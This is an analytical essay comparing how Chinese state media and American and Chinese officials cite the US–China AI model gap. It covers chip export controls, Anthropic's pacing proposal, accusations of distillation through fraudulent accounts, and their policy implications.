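Cheng also quoted Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research. Zhang said China had been two to three years behind in large models before DeepSeek emerged, and that the lag had shrunk to two to three months, or about one generation of models, since DeepSeek's breakthrough. The article gives no method for either estimate.

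Zhang's first figure is well above the range of four to 14 months that Epoch AI measured, and the second is below it, so the two figures make DeepSeek look like a sharper turning point than it was. Zhang may have been thinking of the period before ChatGPT, or of how quickly Chinese companies could copy a particular technique.

The tests DeepSeek chose for V4 Pro had also implied a lag of about two months, but according to the leaked minutes, its founder estimated 12 to 18 months. China Daily had a good reason not to use the minutes, because they were unconfirmed.

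The last three paragraphs of the article are about weaknesses. Yu Xiaohui, the former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, considered Chinese models broadly comparable to foreign ones in basic abilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and using tools. Yu also said Chinese AI chips often ran different software, so developers spent extra time adapting their models to each one. Tang Jie, the Zhipu founder who had warned of a widening gap in January, listed high-end chips, basic model design and original breakthroughs as areas where China had to catch up.

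Yu's point about software is the most useful one for policy. If developers lose time because every chipmaker has its own system, the government could help by promoting common standards, and more money for separate chip projects might make the problem worse. Cheng did not draw a policy conclusion from Yu's point.

### A claim of parity in March

Seven months earlier, China Daily had reported no gap in performance. *China's top AI models match US peers as chip self-sufficiency doubles* (Jiang, 2026) quoted Yu Xianrong, Citi's head of economics for Greater China, as saying that leading Chinese language models now matched top American ones. The article appeared on 6 March, during the annual session at which the legislature approved the Five-Year Plan.

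Jiang did not name a test, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the paper's later reporting. Its October article put the gap at 15 percent early in the year and still at 9 percent in May.

The other figures in the headline are just as hard to interpret. Citi calculated that China's chip self-sufficiency rate had doubled in ten years, but Jiang did not give the rate, and a rise from 10 to 20 percent would leave China far less self-sufficient than a rise from 40 to 80. About 70 percent of the world's AI patents came from China, but a count of patents does not show how many are valuable.

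Yu was mainly explaining why investors had raised their valuation of Chinese assets. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether Chinese models are level with American ones or a few months behind, because a company can make good money with either. Someone deciding whether China needs "unconventional measures" for chips would need a much more precise comparison.

### Fifty out of 100

On 6 December 2026 Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, gave the company's new model, M4, a score of 50 out of 100. Yan told an audience in Shanghai that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint and that a stronger version would follow soon. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, a Global Times article by Chi and Xu (2026), opens with Yan's remarks, though its headline is about models trained on Chinese chips.

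Yan's 50 is a personal rating with no stated scale, and Chi and Xu did not compare M4 with any American model, so the rating cannot be used to measure the gap with the United States. Founders seldom rate a new product so low, but Yan had an improved version to promote.

Most of the article describes how Chinese companies are coping with the shortage. MiniMax redesigned M4 so that only about 0.2 percent of the data enters its calculations, and Yan said the model had become 55 times as efficient in two months. China Telecom trained a 285-billion-parameter model entirely on 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips. The delivery company Meituan trained another model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese processors.

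These examples show progress in training on Chinese hardware, but not that the shortage is over. By Blablová and Rahman's comparison, China Telecom's cluster was equivalent to roughly 2,700 Nvidia B200s, far fewer than the 50,000 newer GB300s Liang Wenfeng thought one of the largest models would need. Meituan's cluster may have been much more powerful than China Telecom's, but the article does not identify its chips.

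Chi and Xu's experts concluded that competition would depend less on any single model or company than on how well chips, software, models and applications worked together. The article gives some evidence for this in FlagOS, a software system from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that connects 35 kinds of chip from 21 makers and lets developers adapt a new model to 12 of them within a day. FlagOS addresses the problem Yu Xiaohui described in October.

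Better coordination gets more work out of each chip, but Yan complained about having too little computing power, which could equally well be a reason to buy more Nvidia chips. Chi and Xu did not discuss this option or mention Nvidia.

### What Chinese readers see

Some state media articles fit a pattern of showing foreigners China's successes and telling people at home what still needs work. This would make sense, because foreigners are possible customers, while Chinese officials and engineers have to fix the weaknesses. In January 2025, CGTN's English profile of DeepSeek left out Liang's remark about chip bans. That April, *People's Daily* printed Tang Jie's complaint that China's high-quality data were scattered.

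Economic Daily's *坚持AI自主可控与开放合作并举* (2026), a commentary of 30 October, also starts from a weakness, arguing that an industry cannot be secure while it depends on others for high-end chips and basic software frameworks. It adds that a country cannot keep producing leading models in isolation, and concludes that China has to combine independent and controllable technology with open cooperation. People's Daily's *牢牢掌握人工智能发展和治理主动权* (2026), a theoretical article of 11 March, begins with a similar instruction from Xi to legislators from Jiangsu that China should cooperate internationally but remain self-reliant.

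On 10 August, People's Daily's *开放共赢是人工智能发展的必由之路* (2026) told Chinese readers that their country's open models had gone from an option to a necessity for many developers abroad. As evidence, the commentary cited a letter to the US government in which an association of nearly 200 Silicon Valley start-ups opposed limits on American companies' use of Chinese open models. The letter is good evidence of demand but weak evidence about the gap, since a start-up may want a cheap model it can modify even if that model is a year behind.

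State television's Chinese-language discussion of Qwen in January 2026 was mostly about success, while China Daily and Global Times reported shortages of chips and computing power to foreign readers. Xinhua's English account of Xi's July speech to scientists was harsher than its Chinese one.

The table gives examples from a very large output. They show that certain kinds of coverage exist, but not how common each kind is.

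| Date in 2026 | Outlet and language | Figure or other evidence, and its source | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Jiang in China Daily, English | Models "matching" US ones, from a Citi economist | China's AI industry has entered a defining phase |
| 11 March | People's Daily, Chinese | Xi's remarks to Jiangsu legislators | Cooperate abroad but stay self-reliant |
| 10 August | People's Daily, Chinese | Letter from an association of nearly 200 US start-ups | Openness is the way to develop AI |
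| 9 October | China Daily, English | 3 percent, from Bloomberg Intelligence; two to three months, from Zhang Yaqin | China is catching up but is still weak in chips and original research |
| 30 October | Economic Daily, Chinese | Dependence on others for chips and software frameworks | Combine home-grown technology with openness |
| 6 December | Chi and Xu in Global Times, English | 50 out of 100, from MiniMax's founder | Chinese chips, software and models must work together |

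Chinese readers can also find plenty of unfavourable figures outside the central state media. In June 谢 (2026), in *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题*, a column on the technology site DoNews, wrote that research had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, the same figure as CAISI's. 谢 blamed the lag on a lack of advanced chips and said Chinese chips could still do only minor jobs in training. In July 邱 (2026), in *中美正在建设两个不同的人工智能世界*, gave Stanford's 2.7 as the gap between the best models, but an introductory summary on the business site Huxiu added that China was still constrained in chips, core software and global cloud services.

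Even Guancha, which is often fiercely critical of Washington, acknowledged in August that Chinese models still trailed the most advanced American ones (冯, 2026, *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难？*). Cai Cuihong, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University, told 冯 that China faced challenges in core technology, in practical applications and in building an international following. Cai also predicted that further American pressure would push Chinese companies to compete through open models instead of chasing closed American ones.

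Three outlets described the same Bloomberg Intelligence report within five days, so their coverage can be compared more directly. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) and 观察者网 gave Chinese readers the name of the test, the scores, DeepSeek's sixth place and at least some of Lea's warnings. China Daily gave its English readers none of these but added the criticisms from Yu and Tang.

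This contrast may not reflect a difference between foreign and domestic coverage, because the outlets differ in more than language. Neither of the Chinese-language outlets is a central state newspaper, and both were mainly summarising one report, while Cheng wrote a broader article about the industry. 观察者网 also had its own slant, describing American accusations of distillation as groundless.

### Why the figures are mostly foreign

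All the precise measurements of model performance in the October China Daily article came from foreign organisations, as did the March claim of parity. This may be partly because foreign readers would be less likely to dismiss an American company's figures as Chinese boasting. But reporters everywhere rely on the same few tests. Fortune (2026) also reported that China had nearly closed the performance gap, and Caixin, a commercial Chinese outlet, covered the same Stanford report under the headline *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

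State media also use figures from Chinese sources. Zhang's estimate came from a Chinese academic, and Yan's score from the head of a Chinese company. Chi and Xu cited industry data showing that the country's computing capacity had grown by 146 percent in a year and that about 2 million AI processors for data centres were shipped in the first half of 2026. They wrote that the Chinese share of these processors was rising but did not give it.

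The optimistic English coverage may have a political motive. Chris Miller, the author of a history of the chip industry, told TIME that Beijing "wants to make Washington think that it doesn't need U.S. chips". Miller was talking about restrictions on chip imports, but a headline about a 3 percent gap would serve the same purpose.

If that was China Daily's aim, Cheng had an obvious reason to include Bloomberg's observation, reported by 凤凰网, that the progress of Chinese models had led people to question whether American limits on technology exports were working. Cheng left it out and ended with Tang, who said that China still needed to catch up in high-end chips.

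## How Americans argue from the same figures

China Daily did not report that the 3 percent gap had made some people doubt American export controls. Americans had been arguing about those controls since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and both sides have cited a small gap as evidence.

### Chip controls

That same month, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for tighter controls in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He estimated that DeepSeek V3 performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older. He disagreed with people who took DeepSeek's low costs as proof that chips no longer mattered much. When better methods make each chip more productive, he argued, companies train stronger models instead of buying fewer chips, and because American companies can adopt the same methods, the number of chips still decides who leads. He expected AI smarter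 than almost all humans to need millions of chips, perhaps by 2026 or 2027, and thought that well-enforced controls could stop China from getting that many.

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, claimed an even smaller gap and wanted sales to resume. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure because they had made Nvidia lose its Chinese customers and pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. In November 2025 he said that China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States in AI. He was arguing that the United States would stay ahead if developers everywhere, including in China, built on American chips, not estimating the size of the gap.

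Both men had commercial interests. Huang put the Chinese market for data-centre chips at $50 billion a year. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers and with Chinese buyers for chips.

The lag alone cannot show who was right, because the effect of the controls also depends on a number that nobody can observe:

effect of controls = actual lag − lag without controls

If Chinese models are six months behind, the controls have added four months or nothing, depending on whether the gap would otherwise have been two months or six. Liang Wenfeng and Lin Junyang both blamed a shortage of compute, which is good evidence for the view that the controls work. Chinese chipmakers' growing share of their home market supports Huang's complaint. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Huawei expected to produce 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips that year, and that Cambricon, another Chinese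 chipmaker, planned to deliver 500,000 of its own. Amodei and Huang could both be right about the effects if the controls slow Chinese models now and help Chinese chipmakers later, as Chan believes.

The US government partly moved towards Huang's position in January 2026. It stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips like the H200 and began to review applications case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires assurances that the sales will not take manufacturing capacity away from American customers and that Chinese buyers will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Nvidia's most advanced chips remained off limits.

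Beijing let in few of the chips, which weakened Huang's argument. David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said the Chinese government wanted "semiconductor independence". If so, offering chips does little to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia, because their own government will limit how many they can buy.

Huang kept playing down the danger from Chinese AI. In July 2026 he told Axios that excellent open models "should be used", according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run such models, so it benefits from their popularity wherever they come from. Nvidia announced Huang's resignation on 12 November and said five days later that it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China.

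### Kimi K3 and American regulation

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 turned attention to domestic US rules. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. It described three questions facing the government: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open models at home, and how to persuade more of the world to use American AI.

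The estimate of "weeks" came within days of K3's release. On 8 July, CAISI had estimated the lag at six months, using the slightly older GLM-5.2. K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index in July. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released stronger models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

Sacks responded to K3 on 17 July. He had given up his White House title by then but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes him calling the release "concerning", because K3 was the first Chinese model to lead a ranking for designing web pages and apps and was "at or near the frontier" on other tests. He wrote that Americans were hampering themselves with bans on new data centres and proposals for federal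 agencies to approve models before release, and that "this is how you lose the AI race".

A small lead would be a reason to avoid rules that slow developers down a lot. But no federal law required developers to get approval when Moonshot released K3, so such a law cannot explain how Moonshot caught up. Sacks used K3 as a new example in arguing for light regulation, which Axios noted he had recommended for years. In June 2025, he had already put the lag at perhaps three to six months.

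Over the following weekend, Sacks also blamed American companies' own safeguards. "Woke lobotomized models are the enemy of American competitiveness," he wrote, singling out Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The ranking he had cited is weak evidence for this because it tests web design, which safeguards against hacking or offensive content should rarely affect. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, disputed Sacks's criticisms, and Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, then called Ball a "supreme idiot".

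Sacks's best argument was that the rest of the world would not follow American rules. Once Moonshot publishes a model's weights, an American regulator cannot recall them. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing every model, American or Chinese, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and admitting to the American market only those that pass. This would treat competitors equally and give companies that want American customers a reason to comply. It would do little to stop a criminal who has already downloaded the model. A criminal also does not need the world's best model, so for this danger, what the Chinese model can do matters more than how far it trails American ones.

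### A lead as room for caution

Amodei argued at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that a country that is ahead can lose some time without falling behind. He said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, slowing down would become a matter between him and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In his view, export controls make up for the time that developers would lose by being cautious.

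By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for a law that would let the government block the release of models that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would help it against competitors.

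This proposal depends on an American lead of several months, and on chip controls or something else to maintain it. If Chinese companies kept going at full speed and the wait delayed American progress by its full length, the wait would use up between a third and a half of a six-month lead. With a lead of three weeks, the United States would fall behind. Two waits would use up most or all of the six months, unless American companies gained time elsewhere.

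Chan also thought the United States was ahead, but drew a different conclusion. In his testimony he put China's best models "several months or more" behind and said the United States would have a decisive advantage if only compute and the race to human-level general AI mattered. He supported the controls but wanted most of the American effort to go into energy for data centres, American open models, and computers for university researchers. He said China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American data centres faced a growing shortage of power.

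Chan recommended common safety rules with China and channels for sharing information about suspicious use of models, because someone planning an attack could split the work between American and Chinese models so that neither company noticed. This argument would hold even if the two countries were level. Chan did not ask for a slowdown.

### The accusations of distillation

Many American officials had another explanation for the small gap. They said Chinese companies were copying American models through distillation.

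In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of harvesting answers from its Claude models in more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 fake accounts, according to an earlier Just Security article. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its access restrictions. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation and promised to help American companies identify it, according to PBS (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Kratsios doubted whether the abilities of distilled models would last as American companies got better at detecting distillation.

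Six days after K3 appeared, Kratsios wrote that the White House had information that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable in this way to develop K3, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. He said Moonshot had built a platform that could switch quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. By then Trump was under pressure to treat Chinese open models as a security threat, according to TechCentral.ie (2026).

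On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies also listed which American models each company had targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

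### The Chinese reply

China's commerce ministry answered the accusation against Moonshot on 27 July, in a statement CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The spokesperson said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson also said that large American multinationals had described distillation as a common technique in the industry.

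Chinese officials took a slightly softer line in private. At talks in Chengdu that month, they defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI but said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation. They made no concrete commitments.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "distil". A developer can distil its own large model into a small one that is cheaper to run, or distil an open model whose licence permits it. American critics don't object to either practice. Their complaint is about collecting answers from closed models through false accounts, in breach of OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms for customers. "Everyone distils" is a good defence of the technique, but it doesn't address the alleged use of 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

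The Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. They found no instruction in government documents for companies to distil American models. These findings fit Luong's description of factories using small models, and they are a reason to be cautious about the agencies' suggestion that copying American models is a critical part of Chinese industrial policy.

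The ministry's spokesperson also argued from the gap, saying Washington had ignored the "extremely short interval" between the release of American frontier models and Chinese ones. The point was presumably that a company could not have waited for an American model and then copied it so quickly.

K3's dates partly support this. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. A company could hardly train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch in that time, so most of K3's basic training must have come earlier, which is good evidence that K3 is more than a copy of Fable. But Moonshot could still have used Fable, because developers often use another model's answers only in the last stages of training, when they teach a model to reason or to finish long tasks, and 37 days could be enough for that. The dates also don't rule out distillation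 of older Claude models.

### How much of the gap did copying close?

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The quantities alone do not settle the question. According to CyberScoop, the agencies counted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges. Developers commonly train a large model on more than ten trillion tokens, so ten billion would be less than a thousandth of that. But small amounts of good material can have a large effect late in training. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and further trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on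 the resulting 10,750 examples.

Chan thought Chinese companies' published research showed real innovation, and noted that American researchers recognised it. Luong supports this with the example of techniques that DeepSeek helped to popularise in leading models everywhere. "The core" therefore seems too strong for the whole industry, although it may be right for some companies and some skills. Access to American answers probably saved Chinese companies months on reasoning and coding, where good worked examples are expensive to produce.

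The two explanations support different policies. If copying closed most of the gap, American companies can widen it again by checking who their customers are and blocking suspicious accounts. Washington could then rely less on chip controls, and American researchers would have less reason to fear that they had lost their advantage. If research closed most of the gap, blocking accounts will do little, and the United States has to do better research or limit the compute that Chinese researchers use.

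Copying also affects how much of their lead American companies would lose during Amodei's proposed wait. Suppose Chinese models are six months behind and American companies delay their next model by three months. If Chinese companies develop their own methods, they keep working and the lead falls to three months. If they can only copy, they must wait for the American model too, and they stay six months behind. The more an American official believes the distillation theory, the less that official should worry that a short delay would hand China the lead. Sacks and Kratsios were both close to Trump, but Sacks's warning about approval rules makes most sense if Moonshot can advance without American models to copy.

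Closing the gap by copying would leave China dependent on foreign companies that can cut off the supply, as they can with imported chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Liang had said much the same about imitation in 2024. A Chinese official who accepted the American accusation would have a stronger argument for spending on basic research than one who believed the ministry's denial.

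### The November rule on overseas chips

Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in other countries. In mid-November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, issued a rule to stop this. BIS (2026) said the rule would bring controls on remote access closer to the existing controls on shipping chips.

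The Commerce Department's rule on selling AI chips abroad took effect on 19 November. Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that data centres and chip exporters must check whether companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo directly or indirectly own or control their customers. Sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need new licences, because the commerce secretary considers these countries more likely than most to pass chips on. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get a licence. The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

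The size of the gap does not seem to have determined when Commerce issued its remote-access rule. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) connected the rule to Huang's resignation the week before, which had increased concern about Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Commerce also issued it days before Trump and Xi were due to hold a summit in Shenzhen.

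The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives the best early evidence of the effects, citing unnamed sources. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. One source attributed the delay partly to American safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

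Asian data centres were already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell 7 percent, to $7.19 an hour, between the end of October and late November. The drop is consistent with disappearing Chinese demand, but weaker demand from other customers could have the same effect.

A longer interval between releases increases the lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last one was. If the best American models improve steadily, then over a full cycle

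average lag = lag on release day + interval between releases ÷ 2

If each new model is four months behind when it is released, a company that releases one every six months is seven months behind on average and ten months behind just before the next release. With a release every 12 months, the average is ten months and the maximum is 16. China's overall lag would grow by less if other Chinese companies released strong models in between. But those companies also rent chips abroad, so Moonshot would probably not be the only one to slow down.

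The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also predicted that the gap with American companies would widen, and a summary from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* used even stronger language. The nine-month lag in Ahmed's headline would be three months longer than CAISI's July estimate but well within the range that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. "Dire" may therefore overstate the danger unless Moonshot's worst case comes true.

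Z.ai may already have found a partial way around the delay. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, Chinese companies can make up for some of the lost compute with better methods, as Liang argued in 2024 that they should.

American companies improved their defences against distillation at about the same time as Washington restricted overseas computing. If the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible. Kratsios could cite the same figure to credit the defences as Amodei could to credit the chip controls.

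### Paired conclusions

The table matches American and Chinese speakers who described the gap similarly, though in different units. The October draft rules do not state a gap, but their top-ten test applies to more models as Chinese companies catch up.

| Reading of the gap | American conclusion | Chinese conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Amodei, January 2025 (lag of seven to ten months): tighten chip controls. Huang, November 2025 ("nanoseconds"): sell American technology to everyone | Commerce and science ministries, October 2026 (world top ten): require permission to export the strongest models |
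| Large | Chan, April 2026 (spending on compute): keep the controls, but put more effort into energy, open models and research | Liang, May 2026 (lag of 12 to 18 months, one-twentieth of the compute): raise money and buy as many chips as possible |
| Shrinking | Sacks, July 2026 (rankings): do not add approval rules | Commerce ministry, July 2026 (short interval between releases): the United States should drop its accusations and threats |
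| Growing | Kratsios, April 2026 (distilled abilities may not last): keep improving defences against distillation | Tang Jie, January 2026 ("might still be widening"): give researchers more time to innovate |

Some of the Americans and Chinese agree about how AI works and disagree only about who should benefit. Amodei and Liang both think that compute largely determines who leads, so Amodei wants to keep chips out of China and Liang wants to buy them. Huang and the Chinese critics of H200 imports agree that sales would keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software, which Huang considers a benefit and the critics consider a danger.

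American support for chip controls has persisted even as estimates of the gap have changed. When Washington introduced its first large set of controls in October 2022, some experts thought the United States was three years or more ahead, according to Chow. When it tightened them in November 2026, most estimates put the lead at a matter of months. Supporters can argue that a long lead is worth protecting or that a short one is in danger. Chinese support for self-reliance has been just as steady, from the "fairly large" gap of 2017 to the claims of near-parity in 2026. Leaders in both countries worry about relying on a rival or helping one, and benchmark scores won't change that.

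But the policies differ, because the United States controls chips that China needs and can try to lengthen China's lag by slowing it down. China can do little to slow American AI beyond threatening supplies of materials such as rare earths, and it puts most of its effort into securing its own chips. American controls succeed only if Chinese companies end up with less compute or weaker models than they would otherwise have had, while self-reliance can succeed even if the gap stays the same, as long as nobody can cut off China's supply. The export rules that Beijing proposed in October would move China slightly towards the American approach by limiting foreigners' access to its best models.

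The two governments also seem to want different things from AI. Chan's testimony and the AI Plus guidelines suggest that Beijing puts wide industrial use ahead of reaching general AI first. Amodei's argument is about who first builds AI smarter than people, where a gap of a few months could be decisive, but a gap that small hardly matters to a factory that needs to find faulty parts.

These are differences of emphasis, with exceptions on both sides. Chan told Americans that the winner would be whoever turned AI into broad economic and social gains, which is much like the State Council's position. Liang is trying to match the strongest American models and discussed the compute needed for the very largest. Chan's proposal to give university researchers large computers also resembles Zhang Zhihua's request for a national platform in 2023 and Li Guangmi's appeal at the January summit. People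 who study research policy seem to reach this conclusion whether their country is ahead or behind.

### Who quotes whom

Chinese officials and newspapers often cite Americans. In its reply to Kratsios, the commerce ministry mentioned a letter from nearly 200 American start-ups opposing limits on Chinese open models, and *People's Daily* cited the letter two weeks later. The letter is useful to Beijing because its signatories are Americans disagreeing with their own government. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of AI that could make it easier to find and exploit security flaws, according to ABC News.

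The Americans mostly cited Chinese models and what Chinese companies did. Sacks cited K3's rankings, and Kratsios described Moonshot's platform for reaching American models. Sacks's phrase "semiconductor independence" was his own description of what Beijing wanted.

The minutes of Liang's meeting with investors leaked on 22 July, the same day that Kratsios accused Moonshot. In them, Liang, the founder of China's best-known AI company, said that compute explained the whole gap with the United States. His statement was very useful to supporters of chip controls, and it also contradicted Washington's view that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed.
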